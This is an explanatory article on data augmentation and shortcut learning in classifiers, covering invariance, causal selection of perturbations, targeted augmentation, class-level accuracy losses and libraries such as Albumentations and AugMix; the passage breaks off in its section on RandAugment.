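# Data augmentation for robustness to irrelevant changes, and whether it makes models rely on the right attributes

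## Why ignoring irrelevant changes differs from relying on the right attributes

Data augmentation means training a machine learning model on altered copies of its training data, usually alongside the originals. Someone building a program to recognise birds might add a mirrored copy and a slightly blurred copy of every photograph. Each copy usually keeps the original's label, which is the correct answer for that example (here, the kind of bird). Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, count augmentation among the most widely used ways of improving how models do on new data. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, trace it back at least to 1992, when Baird built a generator of degraded images. They also warn that Bayesian statistics has an unrelated technique of the same name.

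Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, in many small steps. At each step, the training program draws a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's answers are (the loss) and shifts the parameters to lower that loss. With augmentation, the program also applies a random alteration, or perturbation, to each example before measuring the loss, such as blurring or cropping an image or rewording a sentence. Over many steps, this pushes the model to do well on average across all the altered versions, which Chen and colleagues describe as "teaching invariance to the model".

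Developers augment data partly to get more training examples from a small data set, and partly because the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. This difference is called a distribution shift. A shift is synthetic if a researcher creates it by altering existing inputs, and natural if the inputs are unaltered, as when photographs come from another country.

How much a shift harms a model depends on what the model bases its answers on. A core attribute is a property of the input that determines the correct answer, such as the bird in a bird photograph. A nuisance is a property that should not affect the answer, such as the lighting. Some nuisances happen to predict the label in the training data, and a model can use them as shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia well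 in X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

A model that ignores irrelevant changes will not necessarily rely only on the relevant attributes, even though augmentation for robustness is used in the hope that it will. Some notation helps show why.

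### Invariance and reliance

Write f for the model, x for an input and T for a set of perturbations. The model is invariant to T if

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T and every input x.

Bouyahia and colleagues define invariance for sets of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations. Applying every transformation in the set to an image produces the image's "orbit", and an invariant model gives the same answer for every version in an orbit. This definition doesn't involve labels, so a perfectly invariant model can still give the wrong answer for every image.

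Let c(x) be the core attributes of x. A model f depends on x only through its core attributes if f(x) = g(c(x)) for some function g. Someone who knew g and which bird was in the photograph could then work out the model's answer without seeing the rest of the photograph.

A model that uses only the core attributes is invariant to T if no perturbation in T alters those attributes. In that case c(t(x)) = c(x), so f(t(x)) = g(c(t(x))) = g(c(x)) = f(x). The converse is false, because invariance to T only requires the model's output to stay constant under the changes T makes, and many functions meet that requirement while depending on something other than the bird.

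Invariance to a nuisance constrains what a model uses, but only with respect to that nuisance. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) considers a nuisance Z, such as the sentiment of a product review when the task is to predict whether readers found the review helpful. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if its prediction would stay the same whatever value Z had taken, with all else fixed. The paper shows that, at least when Z takes discrete values, a predictor is invariant in this sense exactly when it depends only on the part of the input that Z does not affect. The part of a review that sentiment doesn't affect may still contain other shortcuts.

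### A classifier that uses only the background

A hypothetical data set contains 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds. The background is water in 95% of the waterbird photographs and land in 95% of the landbird photographs. A classifier could answer "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" otherwise.

| Bird | Background | Photographs | Classifier's answer |
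| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird | Water | 475 | Right |
| Waterbird | Land | 25 | Wrong |
| Landbird | Land | 475 | Right |
| Landbird | Water | 25 | Wrong |

It scores 95%, and would score about the same on new photographs from the same source, so the usual check, testing on a random held-out part of the data, would not reveal the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that a shortcut and the intended rule can be impossible to tell apart on test data that resemble the training data.

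Flipping a photograph of a lake does not remove the water. If the classifier recognises water by features coarse enough to survive blurring and colour changes, its answer stays the same after every flip, blur and colour change, so it is fully invariant to this T. It still scores 0% on the 50 birds in the other habitat. In a region where half the birds of each kind live in the other habitat, it would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

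Training on the perturbed photographs would not have corrected this. Suppose the developer adds nine altered copies of each picture. Of the resulting 10,000 images, 9,500 still show a bird in its usual habitat, so the background rule still scores 95%. In general, if f is invariant to T, its loss on an altered copy with the old label equals its loss on the original, so averaging over the copies adds no penalty. Blur could make the problem worse if it hid the shape of the bill but left the lake easy to recognise.

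Trained networks are rarely such pure cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues combined real photographs in the same 95-to-5 proportions. A standard network trained on them without augmentation had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy on its worst group was 60.0%.

### When invariance would be enough

A model that is invariant to the perturbations would rely on the core attribute if the perturbations vary every irrelevant attribute the model could use, without changing the core attribute, and if the model still responds to the core attribute.

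We can treat each photograph as a pair (c, n), where c is the bird and n is everything else. If T can turn any (c, n) into any (c, n′), then a classifier f that is invariant to T must satisfy f(c, n) = f(c, n′) for all n and n′, so its output cannot depend on n. For the invented data set, T would need an edit (a perturbation aimed at one chosen attribute) that cuts out the bird and pastes it onto the other habitat. The background-only classifier changes its answer with every such edit, so it is no longer invariant. If the developer assigns the backgrounds at random, the classifier's training score also drops from 95% to 50%.

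Varying the background deals with that shortcut. If the waterbird pictures also tend to carry a particular photographer's watermark, the model can switch to relying on the watermark, so T has to vary that too. Coverage is the set of shortcuts that the training perturbations vary. Complete coverage is a demanding requirement because it needs a full list of shortcuts, which nobody has.

Perturbations can also be so large that the original label no longer fits. Bouyahia and colleagues mention large shifts that push the object out of the frame, and rotations that turn a handwritten 6 into something close to a 9. If the altered copy keeps its old label, training rewards the model for ignoring what should decide the answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this danger in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using handwritten digits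 and models built to ignore every pixel change below a certain size. Some changes within that size turn one digit into another, such as a 3 into a 5, but the models kept giving the old answer. The more robust a model was in the usual sense, the more often it disagreed with human labellers on such images.

The condition that the model still respond to the core attribute is easier to overlook. A function that answers "waterbird" to every photograph satisfies f(t(x)) = f(x) for any perturbation, including the swapped backgrounds, and uses no shortcut, but it also ignores the bird. In the notation above, it has the form g(c(x)) with a constant g. Perfect invariance therefore does not guarantee sensitivity, which means that the model's output changes when a core attribute changes. Sensitivity has to come from the labels.

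Veitch and colleagues observed this failure in a model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or neither. Instead of using augmentation, they added a penalty to the loss to discourage the model from relying on negation words such as "not". When they set the penalty too high, the model returned the same answer for every input, and its accuracy on the worst group was 0.

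A model that gives every input the same answer is easy to notice because its overall accuracy collapses, but a model that ignores only some relevant changes is harder to catch. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They constructed images with entirely different visible content for which a competitive network gave identical probabilities across all 1,000 categories. They argue that networks are too sensitive to changes that don't matter and too invariant to changes that do. Flipping and blurring test photographs can expose only the excess sensitivity. To find excess invariance, a tester has to change the object being classified, such as a bird, and check whether the prediction changes.

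### Why ordinary training picks up shortcuts

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which doesn't distinguish core attributes from nuisance ones. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model will prioritise a nuisance attribute if it correlates with the label and is easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. The training images gave it no way to infer that shape was the intended attribute.

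Why the easier rule should win is a further question, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer it in terms of compression. They model a network as if it selected the rule that gives the shortest total description of the training labels:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × bits per example to make up for the rule's errors,

where N is the number of examples. Apply this to the birds. With 5% exceptions, the background rule costs about 0.29 bits per photograph in corrections. Suppose a rule that recognises the birds themselves makes no errors but takes 10,000 more bits to describe. The background rule is then the cheaper one up to about 35,000 photographs. With 1% exceptions it stays cheaper up to about 124,000, and with no exceptions it stays cheaper forever. Flips and blurs leave the share of exceptions where it was, so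 they do nothing to raise the background rule's cost per photograph.

In experiments on coloured handwritten digits, the data-set sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another correlated closely with the theory's predictions (0.976). But more data does not reliably make networks use the right feature. When Marty and colleagues added complicated watermarks that predicted the label better than the digits did, networks with enough data switched from the digits to the watermarks. The theory also assumes that features separate cleanly, which they rarely do in real photographs.

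In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a simple setting where inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, and the third entry matches the label in all but a small share of cases. A rule that copies the third entry scores 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions, just as the background-only classifier does. They prove that a two-layer network under standard training approaches these scores as the strings get longer, even with roughly enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. The network's reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially early in training. Once the network classifies the majority confidently, learning slows and the signal from the first two entries stays suppressed.

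The full proof applies only when the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer, so it doesn't cover a fixed share of 5%. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but doesn't forget the shortcut. If that holds more widely, a model can respond to the bird while still relying on the lake.

### The order of work

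The two conditions suggest an order of work. Developers first decide what the model should ignore, sometimes using a causal graph (a diagram of which properties influence which). They then train the model on examples that vary those irrelevant properties. They test it on corruptions left out of training, then on data that shifted naturally, and finally examine which attributes it relies on, which is harder. This last step can reveal gaps in what the augmentation covered. One response is to add examples in which the answer should change, so that training rewards sensitivity as well as invariance. Language models need the same steps with different examples, because the irrelevant property is often a cue in the prompt, meaning text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. Developers need all of these results to judge how much augmentation can be shown to achieve.

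## Deciding what the model should ignore

Before training starts, someone has to decide which properties of the input are nuisances, because the training data don't identify them. In the hypothetical bird photographs, the pixels don't show that the water is a nuisance and the bill is a core attribute. People can tell the difference because they know how such photographs come about, and that carrying a gull inland doesn't turn it into a landbird. They can write this kind of knowledge down as a causal graph so that others can dispute it.

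### How a hospital comes to predict pneumonia

The X-ray model described earlier predicted pneumonia from signs of the hospital, such as a metal token on the scan. Suppose that how ill a patient is affects both which hospital admits them and how likely they are to have pneumonia. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, draw a graph for cases like this, in which a hidden common cause links the label to the domain. A domain is the source or setting of a batch of data, such as a hospital or a camera site. With the X-rays filled in, the graph looks like this:

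```
               u    how ill the patient is (unrecorded)
             /   \
            v     v
 hospital   d     y    pneumonia or not
            |     |
            v     v
 token,    h_d   h_y   shadows on
 contrast    \   /     the lungs
              v v
               x       the X-ray image
```

Each arrow means that changing the thing at its tail would change the thing at its head. No arrow joins the hospital d to the diagnosis y, but the two are correlated because u influences both. The features h_d that the hospital leaves on the image are therefore correlated with y too. That makes h_d a shortcut, and a model that uses it will do worse at a hospital where the correlation is different.

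An intervention, written do(d), sets the variable d from outside instead of observing it, and would remove the correlation. Assigning patients to hospitals by coin toss would delete the arrow from u to d. Knowing the hospital would then no longer help to predict pneumonia, so p(y | do(d)) = p(y).

Intervening on h_d is easier than reassigning patients to different hospitals, which nobody will do to improve a classifier. If technicians put the token on scans at random, it would carry no information about the diagnosis, even if patients still went to the same hospitals. The causal argument for augmentation is that image editing can imitate this random placement on existing scans.

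### When a perturbation can stand in for an intervention

The imitation works only under a condition that Ilse and colleagues call intervention-augmentation equivariance. Write r for the process that produces an image from its features, so that x = r(h_d, h_y). The condition is that for every perturbation t there is an intervention on h_d such that

t(r(h_d, h_y)) = r(do(h_d), h_y).

The condition is that editing the finished image gives the same result as changing the domain's features before the image was made, while leaving the label's features, h_y, unchanged. Pasting a token onto a scan roughly meets this condition, since a technician could have put it there before the scan. Blurring the scan until faint shadows disappear does not, because the blur also changes h_y.

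If the condition holds, the copy has the same h_y as the original, so the old label is still correct. This gives a reason to believe that the earlier requirement, c(t(x)) = c(x), is met. The perturbation also has to be random. Giving each image a random value of h_d breaks the link between h_d and y, but only for the features that t changes.

Since h_d and h_y are unobserved, the developer usually can't verify any of this, as Ilse and colleagues acknowledge. They used synthetic data to test the effect of a violation. Each input had five numbers influenced by the domain and five influenced by the label, and a hidden cause linked the two groups in training but not in testing. A model trained with noise added to all five domain numbers performed as well as one given only the label numbers. Error rose when the noise also affected some label numbers, but the model still beat one trained without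 augmentation as long as the noise affected at least three domain numbers. An imperfect perturbation can therefore help if it disrupts the domain information more than the label information. The threshold of three comes from this small linear example and probably doesn't apply elsewhere.

### Choosing perturbations with a domain classifier

If a good perturbation hides the domain, then a classifier trained to recognise the domain should do badly on perturbed data. Ilse and colleagues turn this into a selection algorithm:

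1. Split the data from the training domains into a training and a validation part.
2. For each candidate perturbation, train a classifier to predict the domain from perturbed images, and record its validation accuracy.
3. Select the perturbation with the lowest domain accuracy, averaged over five runs, along with any others within its standard error.

They started from ten candidate perturbations: rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing, vertical and horizontal flips, and changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They then trained an ordinary classifier with the selected perturbations and tested it on a domain left out of training.

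The rotated digits come in four domains, at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. The coloured digits have a binary label that matches the colour in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training domains, but in only 10% in the test domain. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on unseen domains.

| Data | Selected perturbations | No augmentation | Selected only | All ten |
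| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated digits | Rotation | 85.7 | 95.9 | 70.5 |
| Coloured digits | Hue, shifting | 17.1 | 74.1 | 65.4 |
| PACS | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1 | 74.9 | 58.8 |

The gains are large. On the coloured digits, 75% is about the most a model could get from shape alone, since a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. On PACS, nearly all the improvement came from three of the four styles, above all sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%, while photographs gained less than one point. The last column shows the risk of applying every perturbation, since using all ten was worse than using none on two of the three data sets.

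The selection algorithm's contribution is less clear. On the rotated digits, rotation was the obvious choice because it cut the domain classifier's accuracy to 64.7%, while every other candidate left it near 90% or higher. On the coloured digits, all ten candidates left domain accuracy within half a point of 50%, which is chance for two domains. The algorithm selected shifting and rejected rotation because of a difference of 0.002 percentage points. On PACS, the domain classifier still recognised the style at least 96% of the time after any single perturbation, and the best and worst candidates were one point apart. The colour changes clearly helped on PACS, but no single one can have done so by hiding the domain.

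The algorithm also has two limitations. First, it does not use the label, so a perturbation that turned every image black would rank highest. Ilse and colleagues avoid this by limiting the strength of each candidate in advance, which reintroduces human judgement. Second, it can find only shortcuts that differ between domains. If every hospital used a portable scanner for its sickest patients, traces of the scanner would predict pneumonia everywhere, but they would not help the domain classifier tell the hospitals apart.

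### What a model keeps when it ignores the perturbations

Two sets of theorems make the link between invariance and reliance more precise. Each gives a guarantee that depends on how the developer has defined the nuisance.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, study models that learn without labels. Such a model, called an encoder, turns each image into a short list of numbers, and training pushes the lists for two altered copies of the same image to be alike. An encoder could satisfy this by giving every image the same list, so the loss also rewards spreading the lists out:

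loss = average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where g is the encoder, x̃ is the altered copy and H is entropy, a measure of spread. The paper divides the hidden factors behind an image into content, which the perturbations never change, and style, which they may change. It proves that an encoder minimising this loss captures all of the content and none of the style, up to an invertible relabelling.

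The result relies on demanding assumptions. The hidden factors must be continuous and must generate the image through a smooth, reversible process. Every style factor must have some chance of changing, and when it changes, it must be able to take any value close to its current one. The encoder must output as many numbers as there are content factors. The result also assumes unlimited data and training that finds the best possible solution. It does allow style to depend on content, which earlier results of this kind mostly ruled out.

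Content here means whatever the perturbations leave unchanged, whether or not it is relevant to the answer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point this out, and their experiments show how much it matters. They rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and colours. They then trained encoders with different perturbations and tried to recover each factor from each encoder's output.

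When small random crops were the only perturbation, the background colour could be recovered perfectly, but the kind of object only 14% of the time, which is chance level for seven kinds. Two crops of the same picture nearly always share a background colour, so colour was enough to match them. Colour distortion alone removed the background colour but raised recovery of the object only to 42%. Combining small crops with colour distortion raised recovery of the object to 100% and removed almost all trace of the background colour.

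The encoder trained on small crops learned to ignore cropping by relying on a shortcut that cropping never changed. This is a clear example of invariance without reliance on the core attribute.

The same experiments show how hard it is to change only the intended attribute. Rotating the finished image changed the object's position as well as its orientation. When the researchers changed the hidden factors directly instead of editing the image, they could recover the kind of object every time.

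Veitch and colleagues start from a named nuisance Z instead of a set of perturbations. Their condition, introduced earlier in words, is

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. Nobody ever sees the same review written by the same person in the opposite mood, so the condition can't be checked directly on ordinary data. What can be checked is a statistical trace of it, and the right trace depends on which way the arrows run:

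- If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer settles on a star rating and then writes to justify it, the prediction must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful, and a common cause links Z to the label, the prediction must be independent of Z overall.
- If the text causes the label but the link with Z comes from how someone selected the sample, the prediction must again be independent of Z among examples with the same label. This case requires the link to be purely spurious, meaning that, once Z is known, the part of the text that Z does not affect is all one needs to predict the label.

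Passing the matching test is necessary for counterfactual invariance but doesn't prove it. Choosing the wrong test can do harm. In an experiment on product reviews where the label caused the text, a penalty that enforced overall independence made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, while the penalty that matched the causal graph made it less sensitive.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that the most accurate invariant predictor on the training data is still the most accurate invariant predictor in a new domain. This holds if only the spurious link between Z and the label changes, while the causal arrows and the overall share of each label stay fixed. When the text causes the label, the proof also assumes that the link is purely spurious and that, if it comes from a common cause, that cause simply adds to the effect of the text.

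The best invariant predictor may be less accurate than one that isn't invariant. An enthusiastic reviewer, for example, may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Because sentiment affects length, a predictor that is strictly invariant to sentiment must ignore length, even though length affects the helpfulness votes.

### Keeping the domain features that predict the label

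Wildlife cameras raise the same difficulty. Each camera is fixed in place, so its photographs share a background, and whether that background has two trees or three says nothing general about the animals. But the background also reveals the habitat, and an African elephant is very unlikely to walk through a Guatemalan forest. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, argue that a perturbation should vary the trees and keep the habitat. They sort features by whether they vary between domains and whether they predict the label across all domains, not just the ones in the training set:

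| | Predicts the label everywhere | Doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same across domains | The animal | Which way the animal faces |
| Varies between domains | Habitat | Incidental background details |

Generic augmentation, such as flipping, varies the top right cell. Domain-invariant augmentation varies the whole bottom row. Targeted augmentation varies only the bottom right.

Incidental details become shortcuts when a training set has so few cameras. Suppose it has three, and the only one in a forest happens to have a forked tree in view. The forked tree then predicts forest animals perfectly. Adding more cameras will correct this, but adding another million photographs from the same three won't.

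#### The linear analysis

Gao and colleagues work this out for linear regression with unlimited data from each of D training domains. Each domain has its own hidden averages, drawn at random with variance τ², for every feature that varies between domains. The model sees those features with added noise of variance σ². The label depends on the object's features and on the hidden averages of the useful domain features, with weights β. Write γ² = τ²/σ² for how strongly domains differ compared with the noise, p_dom for the number of domain-dependent features, p_use for the number of useful ones, and

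K = τ²γ²‖β‖² / (1 + γ²).

The table shows the expected squared error on new domains, beyond that of the best possible linear model.

| Training | Extra error on new domains |
| --- | --- |
| No augmentation, or generic | At least K(1 − D/p_dom), if D < p_dom |
| Randomise all domain features | Exactly K, for any D |
| Randomise only the spurious ones | At most K[1/D + 2(p_use + 2) log(4D·p_use) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)] |

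The last bound holds when γ² > 1 and D exceeds 2(p_use + 2) log(4D·p_use)/(1 − r)², for a constant r between 0 and 1.

Generic augmentation and no augmentation share a row because they produce the same model when data is unlimited. K is the error that comes from ignoring habitat altogether, and collecting more domains does not reduce it. Targeted augmentation reduces the number of domain features the model must learn about from p_dom to p_use.

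Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 5 useful domain features, 500 spurious ones and γ² = 10. With those values and 200 training domains, the formulas give an extra error of at least 0.60K without augmentation and at most about 0.06K with targeted augmentation.

The simulations agreed with the theory when there were 100,000 examples. With only 5,000, generic augmentation did help by stopping the model from memorising individual examples. It still performed well below targeted augmentation until there were about 1,000 domains. Randomising all domain features also beat both generic and no augmentation when there were few domains, but fell behind them as domains were added. The advice to keep habitat therefore has the strongest support when data are plentiful.

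#### Wildlife, tissue slides and birdsong

The three real tasks each needed a perturbation built from knowledge of the field.

- **Wildlife.** The training photographs came from 243 cameras. The researchers cut out each animal and pasted it onto another background, but only one from a camera that had also recorded that species. This changes the trees and roughly preserves the habitat.
- **Tissue slides.** The task is to say whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. Hospitals stain their slides slightly differently, and in the three training hospitals the colour happened to correlate with the label. The perturbation varies the colour along the axes of the two dyes, leaving the shapes of the cells alone.
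- **Birdsong.** The data set has 4,897 clips from 12 microphones, nine of them used in training. The researchers pasted each call onto another recording from the same region, which keeps telling background sounds such as local insects, and varied the recording levels.

The table gives results on cameras, hospitals and microphones that were absent from training. The metric is accuracy for the tissue slides and macro F1 for the camera images and sound recordings. Macro F1 is a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, and it counts rare species as much as common ones.

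| Training | Wildlife | Tissue slides | Birdsong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| Worst generic augmentation | 28.4 | 60.9 | 22.8 |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3 | 75.3 | 31.8 |
| Targeted | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |
| Same pasting, any background | 34.7 | not tested | 33.7 |

Targeted augmentation performed best on all three tasks. The effect of generic augmentation ranged from clearly helpful to clearly harmful. CutMix performed worst on the image tasks. It pastes a patch of one image into another, so it can mix cells from two different slides.

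In the bottom row, pasting animals onto any background gained 4.5 points on wildlife, and restricting the choice to suitable habitats added another 1.8. For birdsong, pasting and level changes gained 5.9 points, and the regional restriction added 4.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from breaking the shortcut, though keeping the habitat was also worthwhile. This result is less stark than the infinite-data theory suggests and closer to the simulations with little data.

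On the wildlife data, the targeted edit also gave effective robustness, meaning the model was more accurate on new cameras than would be expected from its accuracy on familiar ones. Generic augmentation raised accuracy on new and familiar cameras together.

The perturbations helped less when the starting model was stronger. When Gao and colleagues started from CLIP, a large model already trained on images and captions, the tissue-slide perturbation raised accuracy by 1.1 points, from 96.0% to 97.1%. The gain for a small network trained from scratch was 25 points. With CLIP, the wildlife gain shrank from 6.3 points to 2.0.

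Keeping habitat as a cue conflicts with the aim of making models rely on core attributes, because habitat isn't part of what makes an animal an elephant, and a model trained this way can still use it. Gao and colleagues defend the choice because many photographs are too blurred or obstructed to identify from the animal alone, and because Kenya and Guatemala will continue to have different wildlife. This seems reasonable for counting known species at new sites. But someone looking for invasive species should want the model to ignore habitat, since those species live outside their native range. Whether a property is irrelevant depends on where the model will be used, so the developer has to specify that before choosing a perturbation.

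### How the choice goes wrong

A perturbation can remove useful information even when it leaves the label correct. Random rotations sharply reduced accuracy on PACS, although turning a picture of a dog upside down doesn't change its label. Ilse and colleagues suggest that models trained without rotations use the fact that animals and people are usually upright, much as the wildlife model uses habitat.

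Other perturbations remove the information that determines the label, often for only a few classes. Changing the hue removes what a model needs to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one, though it does no harm when the classes are dogs and guitars. A tight crop of a street scene labelled "car" may include the lamp post and leave out the car.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) compares a standard network trained on ImageNet with and without random cropping. Cropping is routine because it raises average accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on the class "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. A 22-point loss in one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes lowers the average by only about 0.02 points.

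*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) examines the accuracy losses that augmentation causes in some classes, which can reach about 20%. Most of the affected classes were ambiguous, often appeared in the same picture as another class, or differed from another class only in fine detail. With augmentation, the model predicted one of two closely related classes more often and the other less often. When images were scored with more careful labels that allow several correct answers, many of the reported drops turned out to come from the way ImageNet counts errors. Using different augmentation for the affected classes reduced the drops that remained.

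The general problem is excessive invariance, which Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated on handwritten digits. The larger the changes a model ignores, the more images it treats as identical even though their correct labels differ.

Even a small perturbation can be unsafe if the model must be strictly invariant to it. A model that gives the same answer after a 10° rotation of *any* image must also give the same answer after two such rotations, or 20°. After 18 rotations, the image has turned 180° and a 6 has become a 9, so the model can't tell them apart. Augmentation usually avoids this because it rotates only the training images, most of which are upright. The developer wants the answer to stay the same under small rotations of real examples and to change somewhere between the 6 and the 9.

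According to Jacobsen and colleagues, the standard classification loss also causes some excessive invariance, because it does little to make a model use further evidence once the model has enough to classify the training images. A perturbation that hides part of the core attribute can make this existing weakness worse.

### Checking that a perturbation preserves the label

No test can prove a property irrelevant, but a few inexpensive checks would catch most of the failures above.

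1. **Place the property in a causal graph.** Ask whether it comes from the domain, the label or both, and whether its link to the label will hold where the model will be used. If the link will hold, as with habitat, consider leaving the property alone.
2. **Have people label perturbed copies without seeing the originals.** Use the strongest setting that training will use, and sample every class separately. Fifty copies of a class without one changed label still allow a true error rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. Automatic checks can cover more copies, but they make errors of their own.
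3. **Compare against unperturbed images.** People disagree about some originals too, so the figure that matters is how much the perturbation adds to the disagreement.
4. **Train with and without the perturbation and compare accuracy class by class.** Where a class has lost accuracy, look at which class the model now confuses it with, and whether the original label was the only reasonable one.
5. **Weaken the perturbation, or exempt the affected classes, and repeat.** If no setting is both strong enough to break the shortcut and weak enough to keep the label, replace it with an edit aimed at the shortcut alone.

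## Perturbing the training data and training on it

Once developers have decided which perturbations keep the label, they usually have an augmentation library alter the photographs during training rather than storing altered copies. The model therefore trains on a new version of each photograph in every epoch (one pass through the data).

### What an augmentation library does

The developer gives the library a list of operations, each with a probability and a range of strengths. For every training example, the library goes down the list and draws a random number to decide whether each operation runs. For each one that runs, the library draws a strength, such as an angle of rotation, and applies the operation to the output of the previous one. *Pipelines*, part of the manual for the popular Python library Albumentations, also describes blocks that group operations. A "OneOf" block applies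 exactly one of its members, such as one of several kinds of blur, and a "SomeOf" block picks a fixed number of them.

Probabilities at different levels of an augmentation pipeline multiply, which makes them easy to misread. In an example from Albumentations' *Setting Probabilities for Transforms in Augmentation Pipelines*, the whole pipeline runs 95% of the time and contains a OneOf block that runs 75% of the time. The block picks one of two kinds of noise, whose probabilities are set to 0.9 and 0.7. The library rescales these to add up to 1, so the block picks the first kind 56% of the time (0.9/1.6). That kind is therefore applied to about 40% of images (0.95 × 0.75 × 0.56), not 90%.

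The original Albumentations library, released in 2018, now receives only maintenance. Albumentations directs new users to its successor, AlbumentationsX, which has more than 70 operations. Some change only pixel values, while others, such as rotation, also move any outlines or boxes that annotators have drawn on the image. Users of AlbumentationsX must either follow the open-source AGPL terms or pay for a commercial licence.

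Torchvision is part of the PyTorch machine learning framework, and its *Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment* includes ready-made versions of AugMix, RandAugment and TrivialAugment, three methods explained below. Kornia, also built on PyTorch, can perturb a whole batch at once on a graphics card. In a speed test by Albumentations on a single processor thread, AlbumentationsX flipped 14,460 images per second, torchvision 2,486 and Kornia 1,297. The test didn't use a graphics card, so it is weak evidence of Kornia's speed in its usual setting.

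For text, NL-Augmenter collects sentence-altering operations from many contributors, along with filters that select particular kinds of sentence. TextAttack was originally built to attack language classifiers, but it can also augment data by swapping words or characters. The user sets what share of the words to change and how many copies to make. Text has no equivalent of a slight blur, because swapping a single word can reverse the meaning. For example, some swaps use words that occur in similar contexts, so they can replace "good" with "bad".

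### AugMix

Long chains of operations soon make an image unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, get variety by averaging several short chains instead. For each photograph x, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw three random mixing weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
2. Build three chains, each of one to three operations drawn at random from a list that includes rotating, shifting and reducing the number of colour levels. Draw a strength for each operation that has one.
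3. Run the photograph through each chain separately and average the results pixel by pixel, using the weights: x_aug = w₁·chain₁(x) + w₂·chain₂(x) + w₃·chain₃(x).
4. Draw a number m between 0 and 1 and blend the result with the original: x_mix = m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug.
5. Repeat all of this to get a second copy.

By default, every value of m is equally likely, so on average half of the final image is the untouched photograph.

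The model then predicts class probabilities for the original and both copies, p₀, p₁ and p₂. The loss is

L(p₀, y) + λ·JS(p₀, p₁, p₂),

where L is the usual classification loss and y is the label. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. To compute it, take their average M, measure how far each prediction is from M, and average the three distances:

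JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)].

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.9 on one copy and 0.6 on the other. JS is then about 0.059. With λ = 10, it adds 0.59 to a classification loss of 0.11, so most of the total loss comes from the disagreement between the predictions.

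The loss here compares only the original with the label. A copy that no longer shows the bird can still do harm, because the JS term pulls the prediction on the original towards the prediction on that copy. Hendrycks and colleagues show a colour change that makes a bird look like another species, and warn that the choice of operations needs care.

They also removed changes of contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness from their list, because these overlap with the corruptions they tested on. Torchvision's version includes them by default, according to PyTorch. Anyone who trains with that default and tests on those corruptions is partly testing on changes the model saw in training. Torchvision also supplies only the mixed image, so the user has to write the three-copy loss.

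### RandAugment and TrivialAugment

An earlier method, AutoAugment, searched for good combinations of operations by trial and error. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the search took more than half a year of computing on one graphics processor. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) replaces that search with a choice of two numbers, N and M. For each image, it draws N operations at random from a list of 14, one of which does nothing, and applies them all at strength M. The user tries a few values of each number and keeps the pair with the best accuracy on held-out images.

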